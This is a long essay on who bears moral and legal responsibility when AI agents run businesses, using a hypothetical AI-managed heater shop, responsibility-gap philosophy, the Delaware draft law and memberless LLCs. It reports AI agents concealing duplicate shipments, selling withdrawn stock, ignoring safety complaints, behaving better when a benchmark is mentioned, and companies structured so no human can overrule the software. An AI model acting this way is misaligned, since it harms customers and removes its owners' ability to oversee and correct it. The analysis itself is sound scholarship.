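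The discursive dilemma supports the claim that a group's judgement on a question can differ from its members' judgements, and it shows that nobody can find out what the group thinks just by asking the members about that question. List cites formal results showing that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The dilemma does not show that the group understands anything or can tell right from wrong, since a spreadsheet could count the votes on the premises and output the conclusion.

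If the modules are copies of one model with the same instructions and information, they would vote alike, apart from random variation, and a unanimous vote by consistent voters cannot produce the dilemma. But copies can still disagree if they see different evidence. For example, one might read the customers' messages while another reads the manufacturer's test certificate, which could easily lead to the votes in the table.

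Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority of three copies that always make the same mistakes is still right only 80% of the time. Anthropic had a version of this problem when it gave Claudius a manager that ran on the same model and was just as easily persuaded to be lenient.

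In a human group, the dilemma blocks attempts to pass the group's blame down to its members, since a member may truthfully reply that she voted the other way. Few people would blame a module, so in an AI-run firm the dilemma is more useful for finding the source of a bad decision. The source may be the rule that combined the votes rather than any one module, in which case the owner could replace all three modules without fixing the fault.

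### Group agents and AI agents

The original heater shop has one AI manager and no votes to combine. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) offers a way to think about such a firm. It suggests that a group agent is really a kind of AI system, with people and procedures in place of electronics. A company run by people would then already be an artificial agent, and replacing the people with software would change what it is made of but not what kind of thing it is. The programme for the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a keynote on a similar theme, organisational structure as AI technology, by Kendy Hess, a philosopher who defends corporate moral agency. It also lists an opening talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

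List also thinks it is easier to separate an AI agent's actions from any human's than to separate a group's actions from its members'. A group agent consists of people and cannot act unless some of them act, so he needs the voting results to argue that its responsibility is not simply theirs. An AI system does not consist of people in the same way. Its designers and owners cause it to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist, and parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. He adds that the people who design, approve or operate such a system can still be responsible for their own part in what happened.

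The comparison has a weak point in the heater's case, because the owner can choose the AI manager's goal and switch it off at any time, while parents can do neither to an adult child. Her position is closer to that of an employer. But the comparison does help to show how easy it is to confuse whether the AI manager is a moral agent with whether the company is one. If the AI manager makes every decision and the company has no other procedures, whether the company is a moral agent depends entirely on whether the AI manager is.

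### Acts that only members perform

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has long rejected the idea that a company can be morally responsible. On his view, responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body under their direct control, which only the members of a company can do. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he argues that a central argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. He also regards the intentions that people ascribe to organisations as "as-if" intentions, as when a gardener finds it useful to say that a lawn wants water, although the lawn has no wants.

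List answers the point about members by comparing them to a person's muscles and visual cortex, which contribute to what the person does but are not the agents of the action. Members likewise contribute to a company's action without it becoming theirs. Critics can reply that employees, unlike muscles, have minds of their own. This reply is weaker against an AI-run firm, because its modules are much more like muscles than employees are.

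The objection about "as-if" intentions is harder to dismiss because it applies to the AI manager as well as to the company. If Velasquez is right, keeping the heater on sale was nobody's deliberate act, since the owner did not know about the complaints and the AI manager has no real intentions. People could be blamed only for earlier acts, such as setting up the shop without any check on safety. That position is consistent, and many people would find it sensible. But Velasquez was writing about firms in which a person had always given the order or carried it out. Applied to the heater shop, his view implies that nobody is responsible for the decision itself, a result known as a responsibility gap.

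Which side one takes depends largely on what one thinks an intention is. For List, the AI manager intends to sell heaters if internal states representing its situation and goals produce its behaviour. Velasquez requires a mind in a fuller sense. No record of the shop's conduct could settle that disagreement, although evidence about how the model works could show whether it has the states List requires.

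### Guilt without feeling

Another objection is that a corporation is not blameworthy because it has no feelings and so cannot feel guilt. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, Sepinwall, of the Wharton School, argues that it makes sense to blame only those who can experience guilt. Sepinwall insists that this does not excuse corporate wrongdoing.

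Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, accept for the sake of argument that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt, and then ask what guilt does. LeBar (2019) emphasises that they aim to show that the collective itself has the relevant capacities, so its employees' remorse does not count. They describe an attitude such as guilt by what triggers it and what it brings about, work out which of those functions moral agency needs, and check whether a company's structure could perform them.

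Björnsson and Hess describe a guilty agent as one that believes it is to blame for something bad and keeps its attention on that fact. It feels sadness and regret, accepts criticism, bears the cost of compensating the victim and is disposed to change its ways. At least some of this must be non-strategic, meaning that it comes from recognising the wrong and not from calculations about reputation or penalties. A company could have what they call the moral equivalent of guilt if its procedures served the same functions. They think the feeling itself is unnecessary, because procedures can direct the company's attention and change its conduct without it. They acknowledge that some readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject the whole approach.

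In the heater shop, the equivalent would begin with the AI manager recording, after the fire, that its own decision had led to the harm. The shop's software would bring up that record whenever a new safety complaint arrived, so that the manager considered it alongside the sales figures. The shop would offer to pay for the flat without waiting for a court order. Next winter it would withdraw an overheating fan heater that was selling well, even if no inspector was likely to find out.

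An apology by email would not be enough, because language models apologise fluently and Luna lost nothing by saying that a failure of Andon Market would be "my failure". The requirement that guilt be non-strategic is probably the hardest for current agents to meet. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts when an added line mentioned a benchmark. An agent that behaved well only to make a good impression would do the same, but the model may instead have inferred from the line which behaviour was wanted.

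Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, thinks that both sides are partly right, because companies can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities needed to be targets of angry blame. Shoemaker calls this a paradox and resolves it by distinguishing more than one kind of responsibility. An inspector who took this view could judge that the heater shop had shown contempt for its customers' safety and still see no sense in being angry with it. People already seem to treat companies in much this way, boycotting them and thinking badly of them, usually without expecting them to feel guilty.

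### The people inside a human firm

Defenders of corporate responsibility have usually had firms full of people in mind, and their theories may depend on those people more than they acknowledge. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chain of shops has sold dangerous heaters. Its safety officer is ashamed, a buyer has to explain herself to her family, and a warehouse worker who had warned his supervisor goes to the press. The company responds to blame partly because its staff do. The AI-run heater shop has no such staff, only an owner who checks the bank balance once a month and an AI manager that might treat the article as a marketing matter.

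List considers this objection in a note. He allows that an organisation may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, but replies that the source of this responsiveness does not matter as long as the organisation as a whole has it. On his view, an AI system would simply need a different mechanism. The reply is logically sound, but a human firm gets much of its mechanism from its employees, who already have consciences when they join and can notice a danger that no procedure covers. An AI-run firm has only what the model's developer trained into it and what its owner set up. The heater shop's owner set up only a profit goal. The firm might therefore be incapable of moral responsibility now and become capable of it after some redesign.

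List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Otherwise, he suggests, strict liability could make owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, rejects the demand for moral AI as too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills a responsibility gap only if holding the group responsible is independently justified.

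The second criticism is persuasive. The owner of the heater shop could sign a document accepting liability for everything the AI manager does, and the tenth customer would benefit. But signing it could not make her morally to blame for ignoring complaints she never saw. At most she would be to blame for not looking. The first criticism is weaker than it once was. List noted in 2021 that early AI systems came nowhere near moral agency. Models can now at least recognise and discuss moral questions, but they have not been shown to act reliably on their answers.

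### A mind supplied by law

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree about intentions. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) deals with this problem by presumption. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which has one owner and an AI agent as its manager.

Section 81-103(e) of the version dated 2 June 2026 would have courts presume that the AI agent and the AIC both know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. If the heater shop were an AIC, it would count as knowing about all nine complaints. It might also count as knowing much more than a human shopkeeper would, since few shopkeepers have to answer for everything they once read and all that follows from it. Suppose a foreign safety agency had once published a warning about this type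 of heater, and the warning was in the model's training data. Even if the model never recalled the warning while running the shop, a lawyer could argue that it was able to derive the danger.

Under section 81-103(f), a court would presume that an AI agent intended each act it took and any consequence that an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably have foreseen. Such a person could foresee a fire after nine complaints and a photograph of a scorched carpet, so the court would start by presuming that the AI manager meant to cause one. A human shopkeeper who did the same would more likely be accused of negligence or recklessness.

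The draft leaves unclear whether the presumption in subsection (e) can be rebutted. The word "presumed" normally allows the other side to bring evidence to the contrary, but another part of the same section refers to facts that a person is "deemed" to know under (e), which suggests the presumption is final. Subsection (e) also names both the AI agent and the company, while (f) names only the agent. Courts could probably still apply (f) to the company, because the draft makes the manager an agent of the company and keeps general legal principles in force, and courts often attribute an agent's state of mind to the business it acts for.

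These presumptions would spare the tenth customer from having to prove what happened inside a language model. But an AI manager that never connected the complaints would start the case in the same position as one that noted the danger and kept selling, even though the second is morally much worse. The law can treat them alike because legal responsibility does not require a moral agent. List reports a referee's point that negligence law measures conduct against an objective standard, so an AI agent might be held legally responsible even if it cannot respond to moral reasons. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, likewise treats legal personhood for AI as a practical tool of governance.

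That candour would partly answer an older complaint. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) write that business ethics and corporate criminal law too often reduce corporate moral agency to "subtle semantics, attenuated fictions, poor analogies, and obvious instrumentalism". Delaware's presumptions are obviously instrumental, but no one would need to present them as findings about the company's mind.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, offers a more principled basis for attributing a mind to a corporation. In US federal law, a corporation is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an algorithm takes over that employee's work, there may be no person with a guilty state of mind, and the corporation may escape liability. Diamantis's "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020) builds on an example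 from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man with a failing memory writes everything down in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does what memory does for other people. Diamantis argues that an algorithm can likewise be part of a corporation's mind, so the law can treat what it does as the corporation's own conduct and thought.

This reasoning suits a company that uses pricing software alongside its human staff, since the software does part of a job that the staff would otherwise do. It fits the heater shop less well. The man with the notebook already has a mind, and he decides when to look something up, but the shop has no human decision-maker whose thinking the AI manager could extend. Someone who already accepts that companies have minds will not be troubled by this, because the AI manager can be the whole of the shop's mind,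 but a sceptic will see no mind there for the AI manager to extend.

### When the owner replaces the model

Suppose the owner reads about the fire, switches the AI manager to a different company's model, and tells the inspector that the culprit has gone. The company still owes its debts. Under the Delaware draft, an AIC is a separate entity from its owner. She may change the AI agent's structure, abilities and training, and must amend the operating agreement only if the changes would make its summary of them incorrect. If the company has no AI manager, she must appoint one within thirty days and run the business herself in the meantime. None of these provisions cancels a claim against the company.

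People still blame a bank for what it did under an earlier board. French's theory explains why, since a company's decision structure can outlast everyone in it. But in the heater shop, nearly all of that structure was inside the model. Anthropic moved Claudius from one Claude model to another and kept the name. It is unclear whether a customer misled by the first Claudius would have had any reason to resent the second.

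The answer should depend on what the owner keeps when replacing the AI manager. If the new manager works under the same one-line instruction and from the same notes, it may inherit the policy that caused the fire. A successor that read Grok 4.7's notes, for example, could have gone on concealing duplicate shipments without ever choosing to. It then makes sense to say that the same firm is still at fault. If the owner instead adds a rule that two reports of overheating suspend a product, and gives the new manager a record of the fire, the firm has made the kind of change that people demand when they blame it, and continued resentment would be harder to justify.

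She might also delete everything and start with a new system. The new AI manager would have no record of the tenth customer, so it could not explain the earlier decision or regret it, even in Björnsson and Hess's functional sense. If the supplier offered it the same heater in November, it would have no reason to refuse.

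## Which people answer for the firm's conduct

Whatever the inspector concludes about the heater company itself, someone will also have to decide which people are responsible. A person who chose to let software run a business can sometimes be justly blamed for what the software does. This conflicts with an influential argument in philosophy, according to which it would be unjust to blame the owner, the model's developer or anyone else for what the AI manager did, though part of that argument is correct.

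### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" became established after 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible for what a learning machine does. His first premise is the usual condition for moral responsibility, that a person controlled the outcome and knew the relevant facts.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes how the machine will behave. A candle doesn't need a written manual because everybody knows what candles do, so a man who burns down his house while using one in the normal way is responsible. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have allowed for that.

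The next premise is that machines that learn from experience upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system in an office tower adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors beforehand, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise these machines, either because the machine is too fast or has more information than they do, or because supervision would cost too much, and that society cannot do without them. He concludes that machines will cause more and more harm for which nobody deserves blame, because nobody had enough control over it.

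An AI manager differs somewhat from the machine Matthias had in mind, because the model behind it usually isn't trained further while it runs a shop. But it may write notes that change its later behaviour, as Grok 4.7 did with its policy on duplicate shipments, and it chooses its words partly at random. The owner of the heater shop could not have predicted the AI manager's reply to any particular complaint, and to that extent Matthias's premise about prediction holds for her.

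### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four related responsibility gaps. They also point out that a bureaucracy or a large company can produce such gaps without any learning machine.

| Gap | What is missing | In the heater shop |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | No person read the complaints or decided to go on selling |
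| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another why something happened | The owner cannot tell the tenth customer why the heater stayed on sale |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a public forum | None, unless a city hired the firm to choose heaters for public housing |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The owner assumes that product safety is the AI manager's job |

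Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. If a court made the owner pay for the fire, the tenth customer would be compensated, but the owner still could not explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that a new liability rule is enough. The gap in active responsibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it opens before anything has gone wrong. If the owner had seen product safety as her own job, she might have prevented the fire.

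### Whether the owner can use the argument

An example of plain carelessness makes the easiest case against Matthias. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict once it sets off. She makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Few people would excuse her on the grounds that the vehicle was unpredictable. Königs infers that a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who worry about gaps to say exactly when that happens. He accepts that gaps may exist but thinks they would do little damage, since careless people could still be blamed and would still have a reason to take care.

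Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there is a gap. They argue that some of the harm machines do is nobody's fault, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to Königs that a harmless responsibility gap makes no sense, because "responsibility gap" already means that something is wrong. This last dispute is partly about words, since one could describe a fire that really was a blameless accident as leaving either a harmless gap or no gap.

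Matthias's argument fails for the owner of the heater shop, because she could have the foresight that blame requires without being able to predict this particular act. He rejects the reply that failures are statistically predictable, on the grounds that a statistic cannot rule out an error in a particular case. But people who take risks can deserve blame without that much foresight. A driver who races through a village is to blame for hitting a child, even though he could not know which child would step into the road. The owner needed to know only that a shop selling electrical goods will sooner or later hear about a dangerous one, and that no person would read the message. Negligence law treats foresight similarly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian, British and Canadian cases in which the kind of harm had to be foreseeable, but not the precise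 way it came about. It concludes that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

The premise that no one can supervise the machine also fails. No one could check every movement of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, but the heater shop received nine complaints in three weeks, and the owner could have read them in a few minutes. Matthias had planetary exploration and medical diagnosis in mind when he claimed that society cannot do without such machines, but a shop for household goods can manage without them if its owner reads her mail.

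A careful owner is harder to blame. Suppose she made a rule that two reports of overheating suspend a product, tested it with invented complaints, and read a summary every week. But the customers write about "a funny smell", the AI manager files their messages under packaging, and the summary leaves them out. It is difficult to call her careless. Yet a human manager who misread nine such messages might well deserve blame, so replacing that manager with software has removed someone who could be blamed. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Königs discusses, says there is a responsibility gap when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same would have been.

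People accept something similar when a bridge collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a version of this comparison. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it assumes the point in dispute, that standards of reasonable care can be set for AI as they are for bridges. Their reply is the better argument for now, because there is no settled standard for supervising an AI manager. A careful owner therefore cannot be sure that she has done enough, and an inspector would struggle to show that she has not. This uncertainty does not help the careless owner of the heater shop, because reading no complaints at all would fall short of any plausible standard.

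### The owner, the installer, the developer and the supplier

A person may have to answer for a harm because she had control, benefits from the activity, created the risk or could have prevented the damage. In an AI-run firm, these grounds often apply to different people. Suppose the owner of the heater shop hired a freelance technician, the installer, to set up the AI manager. The installer used a model from a large developer and connected it to a complaints tool from another company.

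All four grounds apply to the owner. She started the business, takes its profit, wrote its goal and can stop it at any moment. She also chose to look at little of what it does. She is not responsible for what she could not have discovered with reasonable effort. She cannot inspect the model, so she would be much less responsible if its developer had known that it tended to disregard safety complaints and had not disclosed this. Benefit alone is a weak ground. For example, someone with 2% of the shares in a larger AI-run firm profits from its sales but cannot set its goal or read its messages.

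The installer created the specific risk by giving the AI manager a tool that closes each complaint once the refund has gone through, but no tool that counts complaints by product. He could have added a counter cheaply, and he resembles Königs's careless engineer more closely than the owner does. But his control ended when he handed over the system, and he earns nothing from the heaters. He may also have suggested a safety check that the owner declined to pay for, in which case she bears most of the blame.

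The developer shaped how the model weighs a customer's safety against a sale. It can test the model on thousands of invented complaints, which no shopkeeper can do, and it can correct a fault in every shop at once. Its responsibility also depends on what it already knows. After Andon Labs reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Sol had sold stock it had promised to withdraw, OpenAI could hardly call such conduct unforeseeable in that model. But the developer does not know what this shop sells or what the owner told the model to do, and the same model may work well for owners who supervise it.

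The supplier of the complaints tool usually has the least control. If the tool discarded attachments without warning, so that the AI manager never saw the photograph of the scorched carpet, the supplier should answer for that, but it need not answer for what the AI manager did with nine written reports of overheating. A supplier has more to answer for when its tool makes the decision. In 2024, a US federal court let a claim go ahead in *Mobley v Workday*, a case that Blycha and colleagues cite. The claim was that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The heater's manufacturer answers for the defect in the heater, whoever sold it.

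On these facts the owner has the most to answer for, followed by the installer. The order would change if she had bought a ready-made shop from a company that promised to monitor product safety for her. The installer can be wholly to blame for leaving out the counter and the owner wholly to blame for reading nothing, because blame, unlike the cost of the fire damage, is not a fixed amount that they have to divide. This is one reason why legal rules on who pays can't simply match moral judgements about who was at fault.

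### Developers in current law

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective product injures someone or damages private property, the manufacturer has to pay whether or not it was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

Blycha and colleagues point to article 7(2) of the directive, under which a court assessing a defect considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Matthias thought that a machine's capacity to learn excuses its manufacturer, but under the directive this capacity is one of the things that can make the product defective.

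Even so, the directive would mainly help the tenth customer claim against the heater's manufacturer or importer. To succeed against the AI developer, she would have to show that the model lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect and that this caused the fire. A court might accept that argument about software that controls a heater, but it is less clear that it would do so for software that runs the shop where she bought one. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so most of the misconduct in Andon Labs's simulations, such as price-fixing and withheld refunds, would fall outside it.

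The United States has no comparable federal statute for AI. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) on the news site Transformer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The tenth customer is a third party, and the developer did not intend the fire, but a court would have to decide whether keeping a heater on sale is an action "against" her. Such a rule puts pressure on the one party that can correct a model everywhere. It could also make a developer pay for the carelessness of owners it has never met, such as one who sets profit as the only goal and then stops monitoring the business.

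Courts may settle some of this before Congress does. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because the suit concerns a developer's own conduct, it may offer little guidance on cases where a developer's model misbehaves in another company's business.

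### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Someone can be to blame for harm without anyone accepting responsibility for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done through computers. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's simple analysis of blame as causing harm through a faulty action. Each barrier makes the cause, the fault or the person harder to see, or lets people who are to blame avoid having to answer for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum wrote with three co-authors, applies the barriers to machine learning.

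Bovens also discusses the barrier of "many hands", which in the heater shop means that responsibility is spread across different businesses. The owner can point to the installer, the installer to the developer, and the developer to its terms of use. Each has a fair point about the others, and the inspector may run out of time before investigating them all.

Language models sometimes make mistakes, which is a reason to add a check where a mistake could start a fire. People now use this fact to excuse errors, much as software developers shrug off "bugs" as unavoidable, but an error that everyone expected is harder to excuse than a surprise.

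People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when the owner of the heater shop replaces the model and announces that the culprit has gone. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. Blycha and colleagues also cite the case. Nissenbaum objects to such excuses on the grounds that a computer is not a moral agent. List thinks an AI system could be one, but even then the people behind it can still be responsible for their own part.

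Ownership without liability is the most deliberate of the four. Software companies keep the rights to their products and use terms of service to refuse responsibility for what the products do. The owner probably accepted such terms when she signed up for the model. Those terms may limit her claims against the developer, but the tenth customer never agreed to them.

### The person who takes the blame

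These barriers explain how people with real control can avoid blame. People with very little control are sometimes blamed instead. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but designers had given them a misleading control room, and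 the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began. Elish sees a danger that the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 could be blamed in the same way. The driver faced a possible manslaughter charge, although engineers and managers had also shaped what the car did.

In an AI-run firm, the person most likely to be blamed for failures they couldn't control is a human representative who has a title but no power. Argentina's bill provides for a representative, and owners elsewhere may appoint one to reassure a bank. For example, a student might accept $200 a month to be the heater shop's representative. She forwards official letters but has no access to the inbox, and after the fire, hers is the first name the inspector finds.

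She is even less responsible than the operators at Three Mile Island, who could at least use the controls. She could not see the complaints or suspend a sale, and she gained little. Her consent still gives her some responsibility. If the shop could not legally have operated without a representative, she helped create the risk by signing, and she should answer for any warning letter she failed to pass on. She might also have agreed to pay certain claims in return for her fee, as an insurer does, but that liability would not be a reason to blame her for the fire.

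A real representative could have read the ninth complaint on the day it came in and taken the heater off the website, and she is a reasonable person to question. If she lacked that power, she is a crumple zone, and the inspector should treat her as a way to reach the people who kept it for themselves. Shop staff can also be blamed for decisions they didn't make. At Andon Market, an angry customer would probably shout at an attendant about a decision Luna had made. *Find the Gap* observes that the people who build and run autonomous systems seldom have jobs that require them to face the people those systems harm.

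### Tracing an act to a person

Rules about who answers for a firm's conduct do not help an investigator who cannot tell whose software acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult another company's model, while a group of small, cheap agents surveys nearby access points and asks an outside mapping service for help. Three months later, the FBI visits the household because its network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The mapping service says it only relays what users provide. The small agents no longer exist, and no one admits to running the agent that authorised the route.

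Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying each AI action to a human, and they compare it to the rules that make banks establish who their customers are. Thin identification is all that is needed to find a person to question. "Thick" identification means sorting the AI agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can direct incentives at them.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable people and run by AIs. The owner gives the AI manager a digital certificate unique to the company. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents. For example, it could allow a copy of itself to refund up to $100 but not to order stock. A supplier who receives an order checks the certificate, which identifies the company and, through it, the owner. If the heater shop worked like this, the order for the heaters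 could still be traced to the owner even if the copy that placed it had existed for only ten minutes.

Consulting an outside agent can make a second firm accountable. Suppose the AI manager had asked another firm's agent whether the heater was safe, and the agent had confidently said yes. The shop would still answer for selling the heater, but the other firm might have to answer for its advice, provided somebody could show which agent gave it and on whose behalf.

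Certificates work best when the other side can refuse to deal without one. A supplier can reject an unsigned order, but an agent that breaks into a network doesn't need anyone's agreement and may leave no certificate behind. Even when a certificate identifies an agent's owner, it doesn't establish whether the owner did anything wrong. Blycha and colleagues make a related criticism of the technical protocols that agents use today. These can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act.

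### Firms with no traceable owner

Sometimes an AI-run business cannot be traced to a person. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes software that compiles a newsletter from the web, sends it to subscribers and charges them for it. If the record of the software's owner disappeared, the newsletter would continue. Owners can lose track of such a business through carelessness or hide their connection to it, and agents may also create further agents that nobody asked for. Fagan worries mainly about tax, since a business whose owner cannot be found could avoid paying it and undercut businesses that do pay.

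He proposes using old rules of property law to give these businesses new owners. If the software sits on a server that only one person or company uses, that user should own the software. If it runs on a large provider's cloud servers, it should go to the first party to gain access to the decrypted software and take custody of it. Where taking over would cost more than the business is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

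These rules would give the inspector someone to deal with from then on, but they would do much less for the tenth customer. Nobody would volunteer to take over a shop facing a claim for far more than it had in the bank, unless the bounty covered the difference or the law released the new owner from old claims. If the law released the new owner, the customer would be no better off than before. The new owner also would not be to blame for the fire, because they had no control over the shop when it happened.

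Whoever launched the business remains to blame for the fire, and is more to blame if she hides. If she deliberately cuts her link to the shop, she also gives up the ability to stop it, which is a further fault if she knows that it sells things that can burn. Until somebody finds her, the hosting company is the party most likely to be able to prevent another fire. It has no duty to read its clients' mail, but if it left the shop running after an inspector had told it about the heater, it would share responsibility for the next fire.

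Argentina's bill would allow companies that never have a human owner, unlike Fagan's newsletter, which once had one. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes President Javier Milei as saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". An inspector would have to start with the people who set up such a company, represent it or keep its servers running.

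## Company forms that let AI run a firm

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that statutes on limited liability companies (LLCs) in the United States already allow software to control a company that no person owns. If he is right, the owner of the heater shop could give up ownership of her company and leave it trading.

### A company without members

An LLC's internal rules are in its operating agreement, a private contract that the company usually doesn't have to show to anyone. Members can put almost anything in it. Bayern's method uses that freedom in four steps, which Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out. The owner of the heater shop would follow them like this:

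1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the AI manager decides.
3. She transfers to the company the equipment and software rights that the AI manager needs.
4. She withdraws as a member.

The company still owns its stock and can still sue and be sued, but nobody inside it can overrule the AI manager. The software does not have to be clever, but a court must be able to verify its output. It also needs some way to get a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could keep a lawyer on retainer whose only power is to defend the company.

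Lawyers disagree mainly about step 4. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days. These are default rules, and Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an operating agreement can change them. Matthew Scherer, his most persistent critic, replies that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, since New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also expects courts to reject the result as absurd.

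Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger. Several states let people form an LLC before it has any members, and Virginia sets no default limit on how long it can stay that way. However, those provisions exist so that lawyers can keep ready-made companies for future clients. A judge could accept an unused company without members and still object to one that has sold heaters for three years. Even then, dissolution would only begin a period of winding up, which can also last years and which software might manage.

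German lawyers have debated since 1915 whether a limited company can exist without members. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that most of them accept a company that has lost its only member, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One traditional objection to letting such a company continue permanently is that it has nobody to make its decisions, but this objection is much weaker if software makes them.

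### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the dispute about step 4 by giving each company a member that isn't human:

1. She forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. She gives both an operating agreement that leaves decisions to the AI manager.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. She withdraws from both.

Each company now has one member, so the rules on companies without members do not apply. US corporate law discourages circular ownership by denying votes to shares that a corporation holds in itself through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. In *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that an LLC can last without members but accepts that this arrangement works.

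An LLC can also have members who are unable to overrule the software that runs it. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a small sum to join. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and the founder pays twenty to vote against everything. At most 980 can then vote in favour, so the members can never overrule the software. A friend who stays on as the only member is a weaker safeguard for the software's independence, because she could rewrite the agreement and take the money.

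Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech. Bayern's methods don't require an AI to start the company, because a person files the papers and then leaves.

### LoPucki's case against such companies

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the algorithm. The heater shop is not an algorithmic entity while its owner can still change the AI manager's instructions, but it would become one if she completed either of Bayern's procedures.

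LoPucki expects AI-run companies to do best in crime, because they have no bodies to arrest and no fear of capture. He describes a company that matches hired killers with customers and passes its fees through layers of shell companies. Software could offer that service without a company, but having one would let it sign contracts, hold property and employ people who can open bank accounts, all in the company's name. People dealing with the company would assume that a human ran it.

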